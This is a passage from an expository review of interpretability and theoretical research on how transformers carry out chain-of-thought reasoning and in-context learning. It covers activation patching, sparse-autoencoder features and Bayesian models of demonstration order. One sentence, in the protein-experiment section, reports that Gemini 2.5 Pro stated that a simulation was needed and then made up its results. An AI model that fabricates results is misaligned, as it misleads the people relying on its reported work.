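*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model applies a more complicated rule. The researchers trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on rearrangements of five objects, much like the cups described earlier. The prompt lists the rearrangements, and the model writes the arrangement after each one. There are 60 possible arrangements and 60 rearrangements, so the rule covers 3,600 combinations, 60 of which lead to each arrangement.

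Activation patching showed that feed-forward networks carry out most of this computation. The one in the first layer encodes the next rearrangement, and those in the last few layers look up the result. The last layer alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct arrangement's score. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of its neurons to particular arrangements. Each of these neurons responds mainly to combinations that lead to its arrangement, and several of them together produce the answer.

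To check whether the model really tracks the arrangement, they compared the sets of neurons, $N_p$ and $N_{p'}$, that two prompts activate:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

The overlap should be close to 1 if both prompts lead to the same arrangement, even through different rearrangements, and close to 0 if they don't. The model averaged 0.991 on a combined score for both properties, where 1 is perfect. It therefore behaves like a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and uses a table to update its state.

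Under this algorithm, only the latest written arrangement should matter. Errors in older arrangements had almost no effect, but an error in the latest one reduced accuracy on the next step to 1.7%. Further training on chains with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. The model had computed the correct arrangement at the previous token, before the error replaced it in the text. Zhang and colleagues propose that attention retrieves it from there. Even in this simple setting, the model may be able to find an earlier result somewhere other than the written token.

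The algorithm also worked only for lists about as long as those seen in training. Models trained on lists of up to 20 rearrangements were 99% accurate at 20, 53% at 23 and 0% at 30. The table doesn't depend on the length of the list, so the problem may lie in finding the next input.

### Several routes to an answer in pretrained models

Models that learned from ordinary text have no single fixed procedure to follow. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) made what they believed was the first attempt to trace chain of thought inside such a model. They gave Llama-2 7B multistep problems about invented categories. For example, the model might be told that Max is a wumpus, every wumpus is a tumpus and every tumpus is red, and then be asked whether Max is red.

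Dutta and colleagues found several routes in the model that produced answers in parallel, some from the question and others from the chain written so far. The attention heads that move information between related categories were in the first half of the layers, and those that write the answer were in the second half. The vectors in the first half mostly reflected what the model had learned in training, while the prompt had more influence in the second half.

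According to Jia and Mu's summary of the study, the model uses shortcuts and the step-by-step procedure at the same time, and the two routes converge in later layers. This could explain why an error in a written step often does no harm, since a shortcut may already lead to the right answer. However, the study covers only one older model and one artificial task.

Later studies tried to identify which components carry the useful information. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models working on GSM8K problems. They took a small set of features from a run with written reasoning and inserted them into a run without it. This significantly raised the log-probability of the correct answer in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the model with 70 million.

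The 2025 preprint of the study called this difference a "scale threshold", but the published version describes only a contrast between the two sizes. The published wording is more accurate, since results from two models can't show whether there is a threshold or where it lies. Comparisons with random features showed that the useful information was spread widely, not confined to the features that differed most between the two runs. A rise in log-probability doesn't mean that the model solved more problems.

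In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) found a similar spread across attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave the model 32 short word problems, once with a worked example in the prompt and once with an answer-only example. For every token of the written chain, they copied each head's output into the answer-only run, right after the words "The answer is".

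Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying the most influential heads together moved the model's next-token probabilities substantially closer to those of the run with written steps. Random values didn't have this effect. Using values from a different problem produced a weaker version of it, so part of what the heads carry must be independent of the particular numbers.

Dura and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model still solved:

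| Heads set to zero | With written steps | Direct answer | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Most influential when patched with real values | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential when patched with random values | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Removing these heads cut the number of problems solved from 21 to 0, but the heads aren't specific to chain of thought. Without them, the model also solved only 3 bare equations, such as 14 + 312, down from 11. Damage can also build up over a written chain, because the heads are missing at every token. Removing heads chosen with random values did nearly as much harm, leaving 4 problems solved, and with so few problems, the difference between 0 and 4 could be chance.

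### Restarting the reasoning from one vector

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied whole residual-stream vectors, one at a time, from individual tokens of a written chain. They inserted each vector at the same layer, at the end of a prompt that asked the same question but requested only the answer, and then let the model continue writing. Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems with written steps and 8.7% without them. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of these transfers led to the correct answer. The exceptions were six problems that the model's own chain had also got wrong.

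This 99.5% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the chain in about half of the layers, which allowed around 3,200 attempts for a chain of 200 tokens. When they replaced the vectors behind successful transfers with random ones of the same length, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. Since most problems had many successful transfers, random vectors would probably also have led to the correct answer at least once for a large share of problems.

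What the model wrote after a transfer is more informative:

| Output after the transfer | Share, earliest quarter of the chain | Share, latest quarter | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written steps | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

When the model wrote only an answer, it was correct about as rarely as it was without any transfer, so most successful transfers must have worked by getting the model to write steps again. Vectors from the earliest quarter of the chain succeeded more often than those from the latest (33.6% against 22.0%), and vectors from verbs succeeded more often than those from calculated results (41.8% against 19.2%). The opposite would be expected if the vectors mainly contained the finished solution.

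Some late vectors seem to contain the answer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 tokens of output, late vectors yielded the most correct answers, but only after a search through at least 50 combinations of token and layer. When they allowed longer outputs, a single early combination was enough to solve up to 80% of problems. Many of the successes with failed chains could therefore be new attempts at the problem rather than solutions the model had already found but failed to write.

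### What makes a model start writing steps

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for the signal that starts step-by-step reasoning. They ran models on GSM8K questions with two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and the other for written steps. They used sparse autoencoders to identify the features that differed most between the prompts at the first generated token. They then raised these features one at a time under the immediate-answer prompt and selected those that improved accuracy on training questions.

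To raise feature $k$, they added an amount proportional to its typical size:

$$\tilde{a}_k = a_k + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[|a_k|\big]$$

Here $a_k$ is the feature's value before the encoder's activation function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They changed the residual stream only at one layer and only for the first generated token. These are the results on GSM8K test questions, with the average length of the output in tokens in brackets:

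| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, feature raised | Prompt for written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

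A change at one token can have a lasting effect because the model takes its own output as input in later passes. Once the output begins like a worked solution, the model is likely to continue the solution. The feature's activity peaks early and then fades, which fits this explanation. In Qwen models, increasing the feature's activity led to written steps even when the prompt contained a command that normally switches them off.

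In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts such as "Solve carefully" and "Think" also activated the feature, so it isn't tied to the phrase "step by step". It also doesn't simply respond to the style of a worked solution, because a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore", but without calculating anything, activated it less than the direct prompt did.

He and colleagues also did the reverse in Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features while the model wrote out its steps. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the outputs were as long as before. Some of these features must affect the quality of the steps, not just whether the model writes them, though suppressing 25 features at every token may also damage the model more generally.

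*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) casts doubt on calling any of these "reasoning features". It reports that raising three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B never improved accuracy. On AIME competition problems, accuracy stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the other two. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

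These results don't directly contradict those of He and colleagues, who chose features differently and also found almost no gain for this model on GPQA. But the results are a reason to describe the successful features more narrowly, as ones that make a model start writing steps when it would otherwise answer immediately. Whether this improves the answer depends on the task.

This partly explains why telling a model to reason step by step works. The instruction activates a feature, and in several models activating that feature is enough to make the model write out steps. No one has yet explained how attention carries information from the instruction to this feature, or why the weights connect the two.

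### Do written steps narrow the choice of answers?

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* that written steps help by narrowing the range of likely continuations. They compared prompts with and without worked steps on nine datasets, using six Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters. One measure was the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has most of the probability.

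Entropy was lower with written steps, and lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones. But one would also expect this if the steps simply supplied the result. In one example, the steps give a distance of 50 km, and 50 km is one of the options. The choice is easy after that calculation, so the low entropy may result from having solved the problem.

Yang and colleagues also gave models GSM8K problems with worked examples from other tasks. The more often the output followed a pattern of quantities, an operation, a result and a final answer, the more accurate the answers were, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92 across five models. They conclude that the structure of the steps matters more than whether each one is logically correct. However, worked examples about sports, for example, don't show a model how to calculate, so they could make both the structure and the answers worse without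 one causing the other.

The third measure was the number of feed-forward neurons with an output above zero. In Llama-3.1-70B, writing out steps reduced the average from about 820,000 to 790,000 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. In the last third of the layers, activity fell on tasks with open-ended answers, such as GSM8K, but rose on tasks with a fixed set of answers, including AQuA, despite the overall drop there.

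Yang and colleagues suggest that written steps filter out irrelevant information on open-ended tasks and help the model weigh the options on other tasks. But they averaged activity over all the tokens a model wrote. Written steps contain many ordinary words, while a direct answer is only a few tokens long, so the difference in activity could come from the kind of text the model was writing. They acknowledge that their evidence is suggestive and doesn't establish causes.

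### Memory, narrowing or a change of mode?

The circuits in small models suggest that a model uses its written steps as external memory, storing a result in the text and using it in the next step. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) reports signs of this in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. The model evaluated logical expressions that each combined 31 operations, where a single operation might be "True and False". It was 99.2% accurate with written steps and 59% accurate without them, compared with 50% for guessing.

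For each operation, the study measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the model's vectors for "true" from those for "false". This separability is defined as $\alpha = 2/N^*$, where $N^*$ is the smallest number of random dimensions in which such a boundary exists. Separability rose sharply just before the model wrote the operation's result and then fell. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation needed that result.

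The model therefore seems to prepare each result for use only when a step requires it. One would expect this if the text stored the results in the meantime, but trained probes could still read the results from the vectors long after the calculation. The measurements don't show whether the model retrieves a result from the written token or from other information in its vectors.

External memory, narrowing and a change of mode are compatible as descriptions of one process. An instruction could put a model into a mode in which it writes steps, each step could store a result, and the stored results could leave only one plausible answer. The evidence for each is of a different kind:

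| Account | Evidence from interventions | Evidence from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| External memory | Blocked iteration heads; a wrong arrangement spoils the next step | Separability rises when a result is needed |
| Narrowing | None from Yang and colleagues | Lower entropy; accuracy rises with structure |
| Change of mode | Raising one feature, or inserting one early vector, starts written steps | Different instructions activate the same feature |

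The accounts conflict as explanations of why accuracy improves. If the structure of the steps were enough, changing a number without changing the structure should do little harm. In Jia and Mu's tests, changed numbers did little harm on GSM8K but often led to wrong answers in harder arithmetic. The external memory account explains the arithmetic result better.

Models may have a latent ability to reason that an instruction merely activates, as He and colleagues suggest. But raising the feature made all six models write longer outputs, and in Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiment, transfers rarely succeeded when the model gave an answer without steps. A change of mode therefore seems to help mainly because the model then writes steps. The change explains how the process starts better than it explains why the steps are useful.

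The importance of a single feature may be consistent with the finding that useful information is spread across many features and heads. Starting a solution is much simpler than carrying it out, so one feature may be enough to make the model begin, while the calculation that follows needs many components.

### What changes in models trained to reason

Models trained to reason at length usually write out steps without being told to, and their steps differ from those of other models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares 100 chains by DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers by GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 tried several approaches, expressed uncertainty, tested examples and sometimes returned to an earlier step, which is called backtracking. GPT-4o mostly worked through its steps in order. DeepSeek-R1 was not trained from GPT-4o, so this comparison alone doesn't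 show what the reasoning training changed.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The paper tests this with a hybrid in which the base model, the version before that training, writes the text. A classifier based on the reasoning model's activations decides when to add a vector that induces a particular kind of reasoning step. If the hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to do those steps.

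However, the researchers optimised these vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, so the vectors could supply some of what the reasoning model had learned, as well as activating abilities the base model already had.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a clearer difference between the two kinds of model when it studied backtracking. Adding a vector computed from the base model's layer 10 activations reliably caused backtracking in the reasoning model, but not in the base model. A vector from the reasoning model didn't cause backtracking in the base model either. The base model already represents something related to backtracking, but only the reasoning model uses it to backtrack. For this behaviour at least, training changed how the model uses the representation as well as when it becomes active.

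Some reasoning models can also answer without a thinking segment, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) finds that a few strongly active features dominate in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B when it thinks in words, while activity is more spread out when it doesn't. Suppressing the most active features disrupted answer formatting in both modes and, with thinking on, also made the outputs longer but less informative. These features appear to control both reasoning and the form of the output, which is evidence against a separate reasoning component that training switches on.

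## What does training explain that the architecture does not?

Most of what a language model does with a prompt comes from its original training, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. On this view, a prompt is the beginning of a document, and the model continues it as similar documents continue. The order of demonstrations would then matter because order matters in ordinary text, and written steps would help because they turn an unfamiliar question into a series of familiar predictions. Architecture alone can't explain why two models of the same design behave differently after training on different data. For example, Gao and Gao's small transformers developed the repeat signal only when the training data made it useful.

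### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines which words tend to follow which. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. The lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" suggest a concept in which a nationality follows a name, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

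Bayesian inference is the ideal way to do this. The learner starts with a probability for each possible task $\theta$ and updates it according to how well that task predicts each label $y_i$ from its input $x_i$. It then averages the tasks' predictions for the new input $x$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)$$

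Here $D$ stands for all the demonstrations. Suppose a learner considers two tasks equally likely. In the tone task, complaints are "bar" and compliments are "foo". In the topic task, sentences about food are "bar" and all others are "foo". In both, one label in ten is wrong. The table shows how probable each label is under each task:

| Demonstration | Tone task | Topic task |
|---|---|---|
| A: compliment about food, "foo" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
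| B: complaint about the weather, "bar" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C: compliment about food, "bar" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the order A, B, C, the probability of the tone task goes from 50% to 90%, then to 98.8%, and back to 90%. In the order C, A, B, it goes from 50% to 10%, then to 50%, and then to 90%. Both orders end at 90% because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. For a complaint about a film, the learner therefore gives "bar" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in either order. For order not to matter, the demonstrations must be exchangeable, meaning that the same demonstrations are equally probable in every order.

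Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Transformers learned in context after training on these documents, but not after training on a single concept or on random sequences. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, learned in context better than the transformers did. In this setting, the structure of the training data mattered more than whether the network had attention.

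Yet shuffling four demonstrations changed a transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. Each token in the artificial documents influences the next, so consecutive demonstrations are not independent, and Xie and colleagues' proof treats them as independent only as an approximation. Even a perfect predictor of these documents might therefore give answers that depend somewhat on order. The shuffling test also used the smallest transformer, which predicted the training text less well than the larger ones.

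### Do pretrained models treat examples as exchangeable?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested pretrained models on data whose order carries no information. They describe a medical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a model makes up results for patients 51 to 99, it gains no new information, so on average its prediction for patient 100 should equal its original prediction for patient 51. This is the martingale property:

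$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

where $z_{1:n}$ are the $n$ observed results and $k$ is any number of steps ahead. Every exchangeable predictor has this property, so a model that lacks it can't be exchangeable.

Falck and colleagues gave models 50 flips of a biased coin and let them continue the sequence. Over 25 more flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 more flips, more models fell outside that range. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from what is expected of a Bayesian learner.

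Long continuations are a hard test because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will have gone wrong in 22% of continuations after 25 steps and 63% after 100. Failures in short continuations are therefore better evidence than failures in long ones.

Falck and colleagues' results count against a Bayesian learner that assumes with certainty that order is irrelevant. They don't establish the broader conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian, because a Bayesian learner that allows for the possibility that order is informative could fail the same tests. A model trained on ordinary text has evidence for that possibility, since the last few sentences are usually a better guide to the next one than sentences from ten pages earlier.

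### Models that discount older evidence

Coin flips also allow one to measure how quickly a model discounts older evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time at first and 25% of the time after the fiftieth flip. They compared the predictions with a rule that keeps a running count of heads, $\alpha$, and tails, $\beta$, and shrinks both counts before each new flip:

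$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + I(\text{heads}), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + I(\text{tails}), \qquad p(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

$I$ is 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary Bayesian counting, and order has no effect. A smaller $\gamma$ gives recent flips more weight. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, a 2025 paper, extends the idea to dice and continuous quantities by raising the old probabilities to the power $\gamma$ before each update.

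The table applies Gupta and colleagues' fitted values to two short sequences, starting from $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The predictions are calculations from the rule, not measurements:

| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | P(heads) after heads, heads, tails, tails | P(heads) after tails, tails, heads, heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian counting | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 45% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.466 | 19% | 81% |

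Instruction tuning must have caused the difference between the two Llama models, because they have the same architecture. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless describe such differences as specific to the architecture. Instruction tuning lowered $\gamma$ in Llama and Gemma-2-2B but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral-7B.

Discounting earlier flips is sensible when a coin's bias changes halfway, so this experiment doesn't show how strongly the models would discount flips of a stable coin. Calling a model with a $\gamma$ below 0.5 "Bayesian" also stretches the word, because such a model bases its prediction mostly on the last two flips.

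Training may also explain the models' initial predictions. With no example coin flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Example flips changed these models' predictions more than stating the bias did.

### Are models Bayesian on average?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability but ask how much this costs. Let $b$ be the ideal Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction for order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders. $\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q)$ is the extra log loss from predicting $q$ when $b$ is correct. Then

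$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

where $J$ is the cost of using a single order instead of averaging over many. In the tone-and-topic example, the ideal probability of "bar" was 0.82. If a model gives 0.92 in one order and 0.72 in another, its average is exactly right, so the first term is zero. A single order still costs 0.039 nats on average, all of it from $J$.

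This equation holds for any predictor, so an improvement from averaging over orders is not evidence that a model is Bayesian. That evidence has to come from the first term. After 256 simulated coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss with a single order was only 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian prediction's, but with that many flips, almost any sensible method gives the same answer. After four draws from four possible outcomes, the model's averaged prediction was much closer to the Bayesian one than to the raw frequencies, mainly because raw frequencies give no probability to outcomes that haven't occurred. It was only slightly closer to the Bayesian prediction than to frequencies with one added to each count.

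On 1,200 MMLU questions, averaging over 16 orders of eight demonstrations reduced log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and left accuracy at about 70%. The model still got 359 questions wrong, including 319 that it had got wrong in every order. Order therefore did little harm to performance on this task, but it can matter much more on others. In Li and colleagues' experiment on DBPedia, choosing a good order nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy.

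Chlon and colleagues also looked for the source of the order effect by restarting the position numbers at each demonstration in Qwen2.5-7B, without changing its weights. The variance of the model's predictions across orders fell by a factor of 21, but the predictions became slightly worse. In this model and on this simple prediction task, most of the order effect seems to depend on the position encoding.

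Chlon and colleagues then trained small four-layer transformers on coin flips. Order had a small effect with each of four kinds of position encoding and no measurable effect without position encoding. They conclude that the violation comes from the encoding and not from the architecture, but this doesn't follow for ordinary language models. They don't mention a causal mask, and the lack of any measurable order effect without position encoding implies that they didn't use one. As the three-token example showed, a mask can make order matter from the second layer on, even without position encoding. The experiment therefore shows that position encoding is sufficient for an order effect, but not that it is necessary.

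The same experiment offers some evidence that order sensitivity depends on training. Even with position encoding, the variance across orders was at most about $10^{-6}$ in the small transformers, compared with $5 \times 10^{-3}$ in Qwen2.5-7B. The small models had trained only on sequences whose order carried no information, so they may have learned to ignore it. They also differed from Qwen in size and masking, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Xiang and colleagues' fine-tuning also supports a role for training, since it reduced order sensitivity without changing the mask.

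### In-context learning as gradient descent

Another theory treats the demonstrations as training data for a small model inside the forward pass. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes its weights in small steps that reduce the error. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites work by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues as showing that suitable transformers can implement gradient descent there.

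The connection is easiest to see for a linear task, $y = w \cdot x$. Start with $w = 0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2$ on all the demonstrations. This gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention head without the softmax can compute this sum, with $x$ as the query, each $x_i$ as a key and each $y_i$ as a value. The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the sum. But order would matter if the model took a separate step for each demonstration. With every $x_i = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the labels 1 then 0 give $w = 0.25$, while 0 then 1 give $w = 0.5$. Whether the theory predicts an order effect therefore depends on which version of gradient descent the model implements.

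It is also hard to tell from a pretrained model's circuit whether it is doing gradient descent. The way Gao and Gao's readers match sentences and copy labels resembles the formula, but it equally resembles a weighted average of the labels with no learning step. Repeating every demonstration doubles the prediction in the formula, whereas extra matching demonstrations in Gao and Gao's circuit share a roughly fixed amount of attention, so the simple linear version doesn't describe these heads.

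### What changes when a model can write out the calculation

Written reasoning gives a model another way to combine evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the results of experiments on an imaginary protein and all the probabilities needed to identify its class. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian experimenter. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to the exact Bayesian answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

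No simple formula gives the answer to a harder version of the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a simulation was needed but made up the results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal experimenter.

These models applied Bayes' rule explicitly to probabilities in the prompt, whereas Xie and colleagues' theory concerns inference inside a forward pass. Probabilities multiplied correctly give the same product in any order, so explicit calculation might also reduce order effects, but Filbry and colleagues didn't test this.

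### Steps that connect facts from different texts

The protein experiment shows that models can use written steps well, but not why they need them. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that the need comes from how facts are spread across the training text. A page about France names Paris as the capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages mention both France and its capital's climate. A model may therefore answer a question about the climate of France's capital better if it first writes "Paris".

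If $A$ is the fact in the question, $B$ the connecting fact and $C$ the answer, and $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

A model can learn both probabilities on the right even if it never sees $A$ and $C$ together. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through $B$ gives a less biased estimate for an idealised learner that has seen only neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables and guesses evenly about all other pairs. If the variables are yes-or-no facts and the true probability is 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5. If the learner's estimate for each of the two links is a tenth of the way from the true value to 0.5, going through $B$ gives 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.824.

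An experiment tested the idea in real transformers, using ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influence others. A separate transformer was trained on a million samples from each network, in which 25 strongly related pairs of variables never appeared together. In one condition, each sample contained variables that were close together in the network. In other conditions, each sample contained either nearly all the variables or a group based on the connections of a different network.

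Writing out intermediate variables clearly improved the model's estimates for pairs of variables that had not appeared together in training, but only when the training samples contained groups of closely connected variables. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help, so extra tokens alone can't explain the improvement. For pairs that had appeared together in those samples, the model's estimates were almost perfect without intermediate variables.

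All conditions used the same architecture, so the difference must have come from the data. The benefit was also about the same in transformers with 3, 5, 10 and 12 layers. This is good evidence that written steps can help for reasons other than a shortage of layers.

However, Prystawski and colleagues averaged the estimates over ten chains, while a user normally gets one. With only one or two chains, the estimates were worse than direct estimates because the randomly chosen intermediate values added too much noise. This noise should matter less when a step has only one correct value, like the capital of France.

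The theory fits the pen problem from the introduction, because training text often contains 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 29 = 55 but probably seldom contains a question that combines 7, 12 and 29. The theory fits less well with Sprague and colleagues' tests, in which chain of thought did not improve results on MuSiQue.

### What worked solutions can and can't improve

Prystawski and colleagues' theory applies best to prompts without worked solutions. For prompts with worked solutions, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the Bayesian theory to multi-step tasks in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*. They prove that the error has two parts. The prompting error comes from uncertainty about which task the demonstrations illustrate, and the pretraining error comes from what the model failed to learn in training.

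The prompting error falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. In the tone-and-topic example, each additional demonstration that fits tone but not topic multiplies the odds in favour of tone by nine, so after five the topic task has a probability of less than 0.002%. Demonstrations don't reduce the pretraining error, though. They can make it clear that the model should multiply and then subtract, but they won't help much if the model is bad at multiplying.

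If order affects accuracy mainly through uncertainty about the task, its effect should disappear quickly as demonstrations are added. Chung and colleagues found that the effect shrank for GPT-5.2 on geometry but grew in some smaller models. So order must affect something besides the choice of task, such as how well the model carries out the steps.

### Does training find step-by-step solutions?

The theorems about expressive power don't show whether training finds weights that solve problems step by step. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does in a simple case. The transformer in the proof has one layer and no position encoding. It learns by gradient descent to follow a series of changes and write down the result after each one. Every line names the variables it concerns, so the model doesn't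 need information about the order of the lines.

How well the method extends to longer problems depends on the task. If the changes are turns of a dial with six positions, only one turn leads from position 2 to position 5. The trained model's attention then concentrates on the relevant lines, and it can solve much longer problems than it trained on. If the task is to follow one object through rearrangements of five, 24 rearrangements move an object from position 2 to position 5. Attention then spreads to irrelevant lines, and the model can only solve problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Further training on its own solutions roughly doubles the length it can handle in each round.

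This theorem covers a harder class of problems than earlier proofs about learning, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. But the transformer trains on correct intermediate steps for an artificial task, so the theorem doesn't explain how a model would discover such steps by itself or learn them from ordinary text.

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, compared training with and without intermediate steps in 12-layer transformers. The models learned individual facts about 1,000 invented items, but saw problems that combine facts for only 90% of the items. These are the results for problems about the other 10%:

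| Task | Correct answers, trained with steps | Correct answers, trained without steps | Correct intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Sort three items | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| Follow a chain of two facts | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the item that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% | 93% |

All the models scored 100% on the items they had practised with. Pengmei and colleagues interpret the result for chains of two facts as a gain in expressive power. But twelve layers should be enough for two lookups, so it seems more likely that the model trained without steps had learned the answers for familiar items rather than a method that works for new ones.

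In the last task, the models nearly always wrote the correct steps and then gave the wrong answer. The steps list facts about the item that meets the conditions, but a model still has to find that item among 1,000. For a time early in training, models also gave correct answers while skipping steps or contradicting them. Learning to write steps and learning to use them are therefore partly separate.

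Architecture also mattered. Mamba, a model of the same size with a different design, failed to generalise on the comparison task even after training on the same steps.

### Predicting the effect of an actual prompt

Applying the Bayesian theory to the soup-and-waiter prompt requires knowing which tasks the model assigns some probability and how probable each demonstration is under each task. Xie and colleagues knew this for their artificial documents because they had generated them, but nobody knows it for a model trained on a large part of the internet. If researchers choose these probabilities after seeing the results, they can make the theory fit almost any order effect, so it predicts very little.

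Simpler versions make predictions that don't always hold. An exchangeable learner would give the same answers after the examples were shuffled, but Qwen3-4B's answers change. A learner that discounts older evidence should favour the latest label, but Qwen3-4B is biased against that label with six demonstrations and roughly neutral with twelve, a pattern that no single discount factor between 0 and 1 can describe.

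The theory about facts from different texts is easier to test on pretrained models. For a model with public training data, researchers could count how often the facts in a question appear together, and how often each appears with the fact that connects them. Written steps should help most when the facts rarely appear together but each often appears with the connecting fact. They should help less when all the facts often appear together, even if the question takes just as many steps. A theory based only on the number of layers would not predict that difference.

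## Why is it hard to get from experiments to an explanation?

Rival explanations of a prompt effect often predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might favour the label of the last example because its attention heads give more weight to nearby tokens, or because it has learned to discount older evidence. To choose between them, researchers need prompts for which the explanations predict different answers, or experiments on the model's internals, though both methods can mislead.

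### Different rules, same answers

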